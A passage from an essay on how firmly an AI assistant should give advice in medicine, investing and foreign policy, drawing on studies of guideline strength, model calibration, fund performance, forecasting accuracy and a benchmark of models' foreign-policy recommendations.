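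Strong recommendations on weak evidence are common. *Level of Evidence and Strength of Recommendations* (Qureshi, Ross and colleagues, 2025) examined 7,582 recommendations that 23 US medical societies published between 2019 and 2023 using GRADE or similar systems. The societies rated 2,303 of them as strong. Of these, 27% had strong evidence, 34% had moderate evidence, 20% had weak or very weak evidence, and 20% had no evidence or unrated evidence. The researchers count everything below strong evidence as a mismatch, which gives 73%. This seems too strict, because the current guidance, *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025), allows strong recommendations when certainty is high or moderate. By that standard, about 40% need special justification.

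Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, looked at eight Irish national guidelines, half of them about emergencies. Of 151 strong recommendations, 96 rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies. The researchers set aside those with no studies and tried to match the other 78 to the five situations. They matched 55, mostly to life-threatening situations, but none of the guidelines had given the situation as the reason for the strong recommendation. Most of the other 23 dealt with procedure, such as which organisation should be responsible for a task.

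The sharpest criticism comes partly from people who helped to write the GRADE rules. Yao, Guyatt and Djulbegovic, in *Can we trust strong recommendations based on low quality evidence?* (2021), argue that unjustified strong recommendations harm patients and discourage the trials that would produce better evidence. Besides hormone therapy, they cite highly toxic stem cell transplants that did not benefit women with breast cancer. Of the recommendations based on weak evidence, they judged that 41% of those from the main American heart associations, and 20% of those from the American Society of Clinical Oncology, were strong without meeting GRADE's criteria for an exception. The problem was worse in guidelines that the organisations labelled as based on "consensus".

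Yao and colleagues accept that a patient who is likely to do badly may reasonably want an unproven treatment. They object to panels that make firm recommendations without a good reason, and this objection would apply to an AI assistant too. If an assistant tells a user that doctors "strongly recommend" something, the user will probably assume that the evidence is strong, which is often untrue. The assistant should report the ratings for both the recommendation and the evidence, and explain why if they differ.

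### A changing mole

The mole that has grown since the spring shows how the three jobs fit together. Suppose an assistant puts the chance of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, at 5%. Under the earlier assumptions, seeing a doctor is worthwhile if the chance is above 1%. These numbers are invented, but the advice doesn't depend much on them. It would be the same if the true chance were 2% or 30%. Even if a visit prevented only half of the harm from a missed cancer, the threshold would rise only to 2%, which is still below the assistant's estimate of 5%.

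Now suppose the user sends a photo, and the assistant can recognise 80% of melanomas and 80% of harmless moles. Of 1,000 moles like this one, 50 would be melanomas and 950 harmless. The assistant would wrongly clear 10 of the melanomas and rightly clear 760 of the harmless moles. A user whose mole was cleared would therefore still have a 10 in 770 chance of melanoma, or 1.3%. That is down from 5% before the photo, but not quite low enough to cancel the visit. A doctor can examine the mole closely and remove it for testing if necessary, which would settle most of the uncertainty.

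Good advice would be something like "It's probably harmless, but a mole that has changed needs a doctor to look at it, so please book an appointment this week." If the user then asks how long people with melanoma live, the assistant should be much more reserved. The mole may not be melanoma, and if it is, the outlook depends heavily on how deep the cancer has grown, which only a laboratory can measure.

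The user's circumstances could still change the advice. For someone who lives two days' travel from a doctor, the visit might be eight times as burdensome, which raises the threshold to 8%. Sending the photo to a skin clinic might then be a better first step. The mole still needs examining, but the assistant has less reason to insist on an in-person visit.

### How well language models know when they are wrong

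Recent models do well on difficult written cases. Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (*Jev in Medicine*, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on four sets of multiple-choice questions in September 2026 and asked it to give a probability for each option. The table compares its accuracy with the average probability it gave its chosen answer.

| Questions | Number | Accuracy | Average stated probability |
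|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, some deliberately unanswerable | 1,373 | 82.7% | 97.3% |
| Research questions, with the study's abstract | 500 | 78.2% | 92.3% |
| Hard diagnoses from published case reports | 915 | 82.4% | 90.8% |
| Case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 34 | 82.4% | 94.4% |

Readers of the journal had voted on 33 of its cases, and on average 31.2% of the votes went to the right diagnosis. The model did far better, although nobody knows how many of the readers were doctors. The final diagnoses were also available online, so some of them may have been in its training data. The model was also given a list of options, which doctors don't get with real patients. An older model, o1, got 61.9% of the hard published cases right with options and 31.1% without them.

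GPT-6 Sol was overconfident on all four sets. Unlike the internists, it was least overconfident on the hard published diagnoses and most overconfident on the exam questions. Most of its exam errors came from 277 questions whose correct answer was "I don't know or cannot answer". Many of the 277 were about an organ that does not exist. The model chose the correct answer on only 8.6% of them, compared with 94.6% of the other exam questions.

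This may be easier to fix than a lack of medical knowledge. The researchers did not warn the model that some questions might have no answer. In earlier work, such a warning raised the rate at which GPT-4o chose "I don't know" from 3.7% to around 50%.

The stated probabilities were still useful for sorting good answers from bad. On the hard diagnoses, GPT-6 Sol rated 71% of its answers at least 90% likely to be right, and 91% of those were right. A clinic could accept these answers and send the rest to a doctor. But on the exam, answers it rated 80% to 90% likely to be right were correct only 41% of the time. A user who took those probabilities literally would be badly misled, though a developer who had checked them against outcomes could adjust them.

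The adjustment would have to differ between tasks, even within medicine. The same researchers tested Jev, a model that its developer trained specifically to give calibrated probabilities. On the exam questions, Jev was better calibrated than GPT-6 Sol, and 93% of the answers to which it gave a probability of at least 90% were right. On the hard diagnoses, only 76% of such answers were right.

Models also have trouble recognising inconclusive evidence, which they need to do to advise on treatment. Experts labelled 55 of the research questions "maybe" because the study did not settle the matter, but GPT-6 Sol chose "maybe" for only about a quarter of them. *Possible or Definite?* (2026) found that models rewriting clinical text changed how certain it sounded, even when instructed to preserve the uncertainty. A patient who asks an assistant to simplify a scan report could therefore read that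 a "possible" finding is definite.

### When the user leaves something out

In all these tests, someone had already written down the relevant facts, but a patient may not know which facts are relevant. Bean and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some could consult one of three chatbots, and a control group used whatever sources they liked.

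When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group. Users often gave incomplete descriptions, and they did not always use the right suggestion when a model made it. The models tested, including GPT-4o, are now well behind the best, but even a better model can't use a symptom the user hasn't mentioned unless it asks. An assistant that bases its confidence on its exam results will therefore be overconfident with real users.

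OpenAI designed HealthBench, a test of how models answer health questions, to take this into account. It contains 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. The survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that models of the time were still unreliable at asking for missing context and handling emergencies, even though their average scores had doubled within a year.

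Physicians sorted some of the conversations by type of uncertainty, and Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, describe the three groups:

- *Reducible uncertainty*: the user has left something out or been unclear. A parent might ask how much of a medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight.
- *Only irreducible uncertainty*: the question is clear, but medicine has no definite answer. A patient might ask whether a new migraine drug will work for them.
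- *No uncertainty*: a user might ask whether antibiotics cure a cold, and the answer is simply no.

A good assistant would ask the parent for the child's weight, give the migraine patient a rough chance of success, and answer the question about colds without hedging. HealthBench scores each answer against criteria worth between −10 and +10 points, so it can penalise needless hedging as well as false certainty. Whether an answer loses points depends on the criteria for that conversation.

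The physicians who graded answers disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion in 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of cases where only medical knowledge was uncertain ("irreducible" uncertainty), and 28.0% of cases where information about the patient was missing ("reducible" uncertainty). So doctors seem to agree on how to answer about as well when medicine is uncertain as when it is not. However, the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and most cases had just two graders.

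Researchers differ on whether the uncertainty in an ambiguous question is reducible. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) classes it as irreducible, because it doesn't come from gaps in the model's knowledge. HealthBench classes it as reducible, because the user can clear it up. The difference illustrates Young's point that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on which way of getting information one has in mind. Both classifications lead to much the same advice. Nahum and colleagues recommend asking for clarification when the question is ambiguous, and hedging or looking things up when the model lacks knowledge.

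### Letting an AI prescribe

An AI system's confidence matters even more if it can prescribe treatment itself. On October 5, 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatment to new patients without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for long-term conditions.

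The state has given the AI permission to do only a narrow task, not to treat skin disease in general or practise medicine more broadly. A wrong choice in this task will usually do little harm, so the AI can act without being nearly certain. The same system might be just as accurate at choosing acne tablets, but a mistake would be much worse because some of them can cause serious birth defects.

The stages give the AI only a fairly short track record before it gets more freedom. If the AI made a serious mistake with 3% of patients, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in the first 100. A clean record after 100 patients would therefore be good evidence that the rate is below 3%, and a clean record after 500 would be good evidence that it is below 0.6%. Neither record could rule out a mistake that happens once in 5,000 prescriptions. The record also depends on what the reviewers check.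 A physician can see whether a prescription looks reasonable, but would have to follow up with patients to learn whether their skin improved, or whether a spot the AI treated as acne was something else.

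## Investing: unpredictable prices and firm advice

Investing is a hard case for the proposal that an assistant should advise firmly only where experts have a good record. Professionals are poor at predicting share prices, yet the advice that most savers should spread their money widely and keep fees low has strong support. That advice is sound partly because prices are so hard to predict.

### Why public information predicts prices poorly

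Suppose a share costs $100, and published information makes it clear that it will be worth $120 next month. Traders would immediately buy it until the price was close to $120. After that, the information would no longer help anyone predict the next price change, which would depend mostly on news that nobody has yet and that could be good or bad. Economists call a market *efficient* if its prices reflect all public information almost immediately. Someone with inside information could still predict prices, but an assistant's user rarely has any.

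Yates, McDaniel and Brown (1991), in *Probabilistic Forecasts of Stock Prices and Earnings*, asked 31 finance students to forecast how the share prices and earnings of 31 companies would change over a quarter. For each forecast, the students divided 100% probability among six ranges of change, from a fall of more than 10% to a rise of more than 10%. On a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, where lower is better, giving every range the same chance would have scored 0.83. The students' price forecasts were much worse, with a median score of 1.15 for undergraduates and 1.20 for graduate students.

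The graduate students had taken more finance courses and consulted more sources. Their forecasts also varied more from one company to the next, probably because they relied on cues that did not predict anything. Both groups did better on earnings than on prices once the researchers allowed for base rates. The study was small and covered a single unusual quarter, in which 61% of the shares rose by more than 10%. But in an earlier experiment, in 1972, only 3 of 72 people, including bankers and stock market experts, did better than they would have by giving every outcome equal odds. They received scored feedback every two weeks for 20 weeks and hardly improved. Rain forecasters learned from similar feedback, but they had cues that helped predict rain.

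### The professionals' record

*How Expert Are the Experts?* (Armstrong, 1981) describes how the economist Alfred Cowles checked the advice of 16 financial services and the forecasts of 24 publications from 1928 to 1932. An investor who followed them would have done slightly worse than the market average.

Most of the modern evidence is about funds. Managers of an *active* fund choose investments they expect to do well. A *passive* or *index* fund holds everything on a list, such as the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *Measuring the Managers* (Indexology Blog, 2026) reports that there were only three years in the past 25 when most active funds investing in large US companies beat the S&P 500. In 2025, 79% of them trailed it. *SPIVA® U.S. Mid-Year 2026* (Ganti, Flaherty and Didio, 2026) reports that 67% trailed it in the first half of 2026, when conditions were more favourable to active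 managers.

The gap widens over longer periods. Swedroe's *Active Management's Persistent Failure* reports that 95.0% of US share funds did worse than an index of the wider US market over the 20 years to 2025. Fewer than half of the funds survived the whole period.

These figures all come from S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money from funds that track its indexes. An index also has no running costs, so it is a slightly unfair standard. Morningstar's *US Active/Passive Barometer Report* (2026) compares active funds with real passive funds after fees. Over the ten years to June 2026, 25% of active funds survived and beat their passive rivals, but the rate varied a good deal with what they invested in:

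| What the active funds held | Survived and beat passive funds |
|---|---|
| Large US companies | 13% |
| Medium-sized US companies | 25% |
| Small US companies | 29% |
| Foreign and global shares | 27% |
| Real estate | 43% |
| Bonds | 45% |

Morningstar counts a fund that closed as a failure, even if it was ahead at the time. Active bond funds tend to lend to riskier borrowers than passive ones, so some of the extra return behind the bond figure may be payment for that risk.

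Finance professionals are also too sure of their forecasts for the market as a whole. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed senior finance executives, mostly chief financial officers of US companies, every quarter from 2001 to 2011. They asked for a forecast of the S&P 500's return over the next year, along with a low figure that the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high figure that it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The actual return should have fallen between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so for 36.3% of the 13,346 forecasts. The ranges averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, but covering the middle 80% of actual returns would have required a range of 42.2 points.

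Everyone who answered in a given quarter was predicting the same return, so those thousands of forecasts cover only about ten years of market history. But the result held up in later surveys. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) found that the ranges given from mid-2011 onwards contained the actual return only 24.0% of the time.

The executives' central forecasts were reasonable. They averaged about 5.0% a year, and so did actual returns. But the executives were too confident in their forecasts, and experience did little to correct this. After a miss, they widened their next range by only about 2 points on average, and by the ninth miss they did not widen it at all.

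When a user asks where the market will be in a year, an assistant could avoid this error by giving the historical range of returns. Boutros and colleagues calculate that the middle 80% of one-year returns between 1950 and 2018 ran from −12.5% to 28.1%. The assistant could quote that range and warn that one in five returns fell outside it.

### Why unpredictability supports diversifying

A saver who can't tell which shares will do best has no reason to expect a higher return from one share than from a mixture of many, and the single share is much riskier. If the saver could tell, it would make sense to buy only the best ones.

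Suppose every share has the same expected return, its yearly return has a standard deviation of *σ*, and the correlation between any two shares is *ρ*. An equal mixture of *n* shares then has the same expected return as any one of them, and a standard deviation of

*σ*√(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

With *σ* at 40% and *ρ* at 0.25, one share has a standard deviation of 40%, ten shares have about 23%, and a hundred have about 20%. So the saver can halve the risk without giving up any expected return. Adding more shares can't reduce the risk below 20%, because the remaining risk comes from movements of the whole market. These numbers are invented, but holding more shares reduces risk whenever the shares don't all move together.

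An assistant can therefore admit that it can't predict the price of the cheap-looking share and still give firm advice: "I can't tell you whether the price will be higher in a year, but I strongly advise against putting more than a small part of your savings into any one company."

### Sharpe's arithmetic and the cost of fees

The argument for low fees holds even if prices are predictable. Sharpe (1991) derives it from addition and division in *The Arithmetic of Active Management*. He defines passive investors as those who hold every share in proportion to its total market value, and counts everyone else as active.

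Suppose passive investors own 40% of the market, active investors own 60%, and the market returns 8% before costs. The passive investors hold the same mixture as the market, so they get 8%. The active investors must also average 8% for each dollar invested, because the two groups together earn the market's return. If passive investors pay 0.1% in costs and active investors pay 1%, they are left with average returns of 7.9% and 7%. Better research by everyone would not change this, because when one active investor beats the market by picking a good share, other active investors must fall behind it.

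Sharpe accepts that some active managers can beat the market, as long as they manage a minority of the active money. To benefit, savers would need to identify those managers in advance, and past results are little help. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *U.S. Persistence Scorecard* looked at funds that were in the top half of their category in 2021. Among those investing in large companies, fewer than the roughly one in sixteen expected by chance stayed in the top half in each of the next four years.

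Fees are easier to use because savers know them before they invest. In Morningstar's ten-year figures, 33% of the cheapest fifth of active funds beat comparable passive funds, while 20% of the most expensive fifth did.

A small annual fee grows into a large loss over time. Kiplinger's *The High Cost of 401(k) Fees* gives the example of a 35-year-old who leaves $20,000 invested for 30 years at 7% a year before fees. With fees of 0.5% it grows to about $132,000, and with fees of 1.5% to about $100,000. The same calculation for other returns shows why an adviser can be so firm about this:

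| Yearly return before fees | Final balance with 0.5% fees | Final balance with 1.5% fees | Loss from the extra point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $56,000 | $42,000 | 25% |
| 7% | $132,000 | $100,000 | 25% |
| 10% | $304,000 | $231,000 | 24% |

Nobody knows which row the next 30 years will resemble, and the final balance varies more than fivefold across the rows. But the extra percentage point in fees costs about a quarter of the balance in every row. In a similar 35-year example from the U.S. Department of Labor, the loss is 28%. If two index funds hold the same shares and differ only in their fees, an assistant can recommend the cheaper one with near certainty, even though it can barely predict what either will be worth.

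Pedersen (2018) points out in *Sharpening the Arithmetic of Active Management* that Sharpe's argument doesn't account for changes in the market itself. Companies issue new shares and buy back old ones, and the firms that run indexes add and remove companies, so passive investors have to trade. When a company joins an index, for example, active investors can buy its shares early and sell them to index funds at a higher price. Active investors as a group can therefore do better than passive ones before fees.

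Pedersen also argues that if everyone were passive, nobody would check prices, and almost any company could sell its shares at whatever price it chose. Advice to buy index funds therefore works only if some investors don't follow it. Pedersen works for an investment management firm, but calls the low-cost index fund one of the most investor-friendly inventions in finance. The fund records suggest that active investors have rarely gained enough in this way to cover their fees.

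### Where the firmness should stop

How much to put into shares depends instead on when a saver will need the money, how secure their income is, and how much loss they can tolerate.

Suppose two people have $40,000 each. One needs the money for a house deposit next year. If the future is like the period from 1950 to 2018, a fund tracking the S&P 500 has a 10% chance of losing at least $5,000 of it. In the year after the executives' survey in early 2008, the return was −47.2%, which would have left about $21,000. The other person has a steady job and will not retire for 30 years, so they have time to recover from such a fall, though recovery is not guaranteed.

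Income matters because a crash can cost people their jobs and force them to sell shares when prices are low. Risk tolerance matters too, since someone who panics and sells after a fall might have done better holding fewer shares from the start. An assistant can recommend diversification and low fees to almost anyone, but it needs to ask about income and risk tolerance before suggesting how much of a person's savings to invest. As with a weak GRADE recommendation, the right answer would still differ from person to person even if the evidence were better.

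### Claims that AI beats the market

In the summer of 2026, two startups said their AI forecasters were making exceptional profits. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* presents both founders' accounts as true. Preseen's founder said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events. FutureSearch said it was beating the stock market by 25% with a portfolio designed to cancel out general market rises and falls.

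FutureSearch reports that it used AI to forecast every company in the S&P 500 on August 5, 2025. It then built a paper portfolio, with no real money, that bet on the shares that looked most undervalued and against those that looked most overvalued. By May 2026, the portfolio's annualised *alpha*, the return beyond what market movements would explain, was 21%. Its *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a safe investment divided by the volatility, was 3.1.

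Over nine months, a ratio of 3.1 is about 2.7 standard errors above zero. If returns follow a bell curve, luck alone would produce a result this good about once in 300 attempts. But many people are testing AI traders, and those who lose money have less reason to publicise it, so the result is weaker evidence than it would be if FutureSearch were the only company trying. A paper portfolio also can't show how far real purchases would have pushed up prices.

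Luck could in principle explain Preseen's profit too, but skill is more likely. Winning 16 all-or-nothing bets in a row at even odds would turn $35 into about $2.3 million, and about one gambler in 65,000 would manage it. But AI forecasters can spread their bets over hundreds of markets a week, which makes such a lucky run much less likely. Preseen's AI also beat every human in a finance tournament run by the forecasting site Metaculus. Controlled comparisons with market prices have been less conclusive. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes an August 2025 live test of another AI forecaster that covered only 64 markets, too few to show whether the AI or the market was more accurate.

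Some of these systems probably have an edge, especially now that the best AI forecasters come close to *superforecasters*, people whose forecasts have measured as unusually accurate. If so, prices were more predictable than the fund managers' record suggested. But the edge seems limited. FutureSearch's tool for finding bets on Kalshi skips sports, cryptocurrency and questions on which insiders may know more, because FutureSearch does not expect to add value there. Preseen's founder told Astral Codex Ten that the AI could not repeat its gains, because it had already taken the easy profits and similar AIs were now competing for the rest.

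Most savers can't use such an edge anyway. They would have to pick the right AI trader in advance, and its owners could keep the profits or charge investors high fees. A popular assistant couldn't solve this by passing on the forecasts, because if it told a million users that a share was cheap, the first buyers would push up the price before most others could act. By Sharpe's arithmetic, the AI traders' gains also come mainly at the expense of other active investors, which makes active investing a worse bet for everyone without such a system. If a cheap fund open to the public beat its index after fees for many years, that would be a good reason to revise the advice, at least until so much money followed the same forecasts that prices already reflected them.

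## Foreign policy: weak long-range forecasts and untested choices

Investment advice to diversify and keep fees low can be firm because its benefits follow from arithmetic, whatever prices do. Foreign policy has few rules like that. Experts are poor at forecasting political events far in advance, and officials rarely learn whether their decisions helped, because they never see what would have happened otherwise.

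### Tetlock's experts

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going. He responded by collecting predictions he could check and waiting to see which came true (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The 284 participants commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and gave him about 82,000 probability estimates. Many questions had three possible outcomes, such as a country's defence spending rising, falling or staying about the same.

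As a group, the experts did barely better than chance. Specialists were no more accurate than people who followed the subject in the newspapers. They also failed to beat simple rules, such as predicting that a recent trend would continue, and statistical models were more accurate than both.

How the experts thought mattered more to their forecasting than their qualifications did. Tetlock called experts who explained most events with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who drew on many ideas and doubted themselves more "foxes". The foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. The hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own specialities.

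Kahneman and Klein argue that long-range political forecasting is impossible. They ask what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can know how. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts made decades ahead, but it has less bearing on forecasts made months ahead. The success of simple rules in Tetlock's study is also evidence against their claim that long-range forecasting is impossible.

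### Questions with answers within a year

Tetlock later helped lead the Good Judgment Project, which entered a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Teams forecast the answers to 100 to 150 questions a year about world events, most of which were settled within about a year. The project recruited more than 2,000 people, who made nearly one million forecasts, according to Friedman (2025), *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*. The project beat the other research teams by 35% to 72%. Every team answered the same questions, so easy questions can't explain that result.

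The project's best forecasters became known as superforecasters. Participants as a whole were still somewhat overconfident. Events they considered 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

The time horizon explains much of the difference between the two projects. Existing leaders, armies and election dates limit what can happen over a few months, but most of them may change over ten years, and each change affects the next. Tetlock later wrote that the accuracy of the experts in his first study fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Short-range questions also give forecasters the quick feedback they need to develop skilled judgement. Someone who answers a hundred of them a year can learn from the results, but someone who makes ten-year forecasts may see only a few outcomes in a career.

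Predictability also depends on how the question is worded. Suppose ceasefires of a certain kind break down at a steady rate of 5% a month. A new one has a 95% chance of lasting a month, a 74% chance of lasting six months, and a 54% chance of lasting a year. A forecaster who knows only this rate will do very well on one-month questions and hardly better than a coin toss on one-year questions. The chance of lasting five years is only 5%, so it is easy to predict that the ceasefire will break down within that time. It is much harder to predict whether the two countries will be fighting on a particular day five years from now, because that depends on everything that happens after the breakdown.

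Horizon and wording may not fully explain the results, since the Good Judgment Project also trained its forecasters, identified the best ones and combined their forecasts. But the results still show that Kahneman and Klein's "impossible" applies to only some political questions. An assistant that refused to give a probability for any political question would withhold useful forecasts.

### Overconfident officials

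Friedman tested whether the confidence of people who work in national security matches their accuracy. The study covered 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners, all at colleges for advanced military education. Participants estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. Most statements were about the present, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others were forecasts, such as whether Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

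When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. Across all questions, the average official had a Brier score of 0.280, which is worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The officials did know something, because the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence hurt their scores more than this knowledge helped. Even when they gave a probability of 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. They were more overconfident about forecasts than about current facts, although the forecasting questions may have been harder.

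The officials were also too ready to believe whatever statement they were judging. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The two average answers should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110%. An adviser can guard against this by listing all the possible outcomes and dividing 100% among them.

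Officials who spent about two minutes reading about their predecessors' overconfidence scored better than those who did not (0.274 versus 0.291, where lower is better). They would still have scored better by answering 50% every time.

These were quick answers to a survey. Careful analysis can be underconfident instead. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts about the Middle East by Canadian intelligence analysts, which were underconfident. He advises officials to treat something they think likely as closer to 60% than 90%. That makes sense for a hunch from someone with no measured record, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts worse. An assistant that quotes an official forecast should adjust it only if it knows whether that source tends to be overconfident or underconfident.

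### Likelihood and confidence under Directive 203

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires analysts to distinguish the *likelihood* of an event from their *confidence* in the basis for their judgement. The rule is in Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015).

Analysts express likelihood on a fixed scale, where "very unlikely" means 5% to 20%, "unlikely" means 20% to 45%, "likely" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Confidence depends on the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts must not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers might confuse them. A reader of "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" could easily take it to mean that an attack is unlikely.

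Suppose two analysts each estimate a 30% chance of an attack next month. One has studied the government's behaviour for years and has several good sources, while the other has only one defector's story. Both should call the attack "unlikely", but the second should report low confidence. An official who reads the second report has more reason to seek further information before acting.

A research paper from the National Intelligence University (NIU) points out that the directive never defined the confidence levels, so agencies use them inconsistently. Sharing a scale for likelihood also doesn't make people well calibrated. When Friedman's officials used words similar to those in the directive, 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

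An assistant could still adopt the separation, but it would need to describe confidence better, which GPT-5.4 did poorly in the tests by Cerda-Mardini and colleagues.

### Why advice needs two forecasts

A government imposes sanctions to change what happens, so it needs to know the chance of success both with and without them. The difference between the two matters more than either number. A couple deciding whether to hire a tent for their wedding need only the chance of rain, because hiring the tent doesn't change it.

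Suppose an adviser estimates that a country has a 30% chance of giving up a weapons programme with sanctions and a 25% chance without them. Each estimate has a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(10² + 10²) ≈ 14 points.

The estimated benefit is therefore 5 points, give or take 14. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 64% chance that sanctions help and a 36% chance that they make success less likely.

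The errors may not be independent, though. An adviser who overrates the government's willingness to compromise will probably make both estimates too high. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to about 4.5 points, and the chance that sanctions help rises to about 87%. So an adviser can be better at comparing two options than at forecasting the result of either. But it would be hard to show that any particular adviser has this ability.

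One reason is that a test would require too many cases. Even if governments imposed sanctions at random, researchers would need about 1,250 cases with sanctions and 1,250 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 30% and 25%. Drug companies can run trials of that size, but no foreign ministry will ever have that many comparable crises.

The other reason is that each crisis shows the result of only one of the two choices. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if some action or event occurs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) distinguishes forecasts whose condition occurs, which people can check, from those whose condition doesn't. If the government imposes sanctions, a Brier score can assess the 30% forecast for imposing them but not the 25% forecast for holding back.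 The adviser could have said 5% or 60% instead of 25% and received the same score, although the advice would have been very different.

### When a good conditional forecast gives bad advice

Conditional forecasts can mislead even when they are perfectly calibrated. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of asking whether the US economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election. The answer may be yes simply because voters turn to the opposition when the economy is already bad.

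The same thing can happen with sanctions. In this invented set of 200 crises, governments impose sanctions mostly when a crisis is already dangerous:

| Type of crisis | Wars with sanctions | Wars without sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 24 of 80 (30%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Mild | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 25 of 100 (25%) | 16 of 100 (16%) |

If crises of the same type are otherwise alike, sanctions make war less likely in both types. But war is more common overall where governments impose sanctions. A forecaster who gave a 25% chance of war with sanctions and 16% without would be perfectly calibrated, but an official who took those numbers as advice would avoid sanctions when they would have made war less likely.

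The remedy is to compare crises that were equally dangerous to begin with. Alexander notes that AI forecasters could make this comparison across many background conditions at once. Ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. The method works only if the forecaster includes the conditions that matter, and in a crisis some of them may be secret.

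FutureSearch says in *Introducing Decision Forecasts* that its "decision forecasts" show what a choice would cause if four assumptions hold: one person makes the decision, the forecaster has the full context, the decision will come soon, and it is hard to reverse. These assumptions make sense. For example, if the forecaster knows everything the decider knows, the decision gives no further clue about how dangerous the situation is. The assumptions suit a foundation awarding a grant better than a government in a crisis, which may need to agree on sanctions with its allies, may rely on secret information, and may lift the sanctions later.

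### Testing AI on conditional and causal questions

AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but this doesn't show that they can compare the effects of different policies. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, a leading research group, tested models on conditional questions around late 2025. The models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions, apparently because they didn't fully understand what conditional questions meant. Experts who spoke to Alexander expected gradual improvement. They thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters at such questions, and would not guess how it compared with an average smart person.

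The institute is using Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to test causal forecasts. Researchers can save a game and replay it from that point many times, with and without one change. They then know what the change caused, which nobody can know about a real crisis.

Early trials suggest that the problem goes beyond confusing wording. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) reports a pilot in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 made much worse forecasts when it had to take into account a change to a republic. When the researchers replaced the change with a condition that made no difference, its forecasts were about as good as before. The model could apparently handle a conditional question but not work out the consequences of the change. This was a single small pilot, and newer models have since overtaken Claude Opus 4.5.

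Researchers can use a game to measure how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from ordinary questions to causal ones. A game has fixed rules and is much simpler than world politics, so the results can't show how well AI would predict the effects of real sanctions. But if the loss is large even in a game, a good score on ordinary political questions is a poor reason for firm policy advice.

### What language models recommend

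The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has also worked with the company Scale AI to test what models advise governments to do. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) describes 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers varied the countries involved to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models.

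The models differed most on escalation. Qwen2 72B and the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models recommended force much more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The larger Llama 3.1 model gave less aggressive advice than the smaller one, so even models from the same developer can differ.

The models' recommendations also depended on the options they were given. Gemini 1.5 Pro often chose force when the only alternative was not using it, but usually chose to threaten force when that was also an option. With only two options, Gemini and the two most aggressive models recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain. No model did so when advising China, India or Russia.

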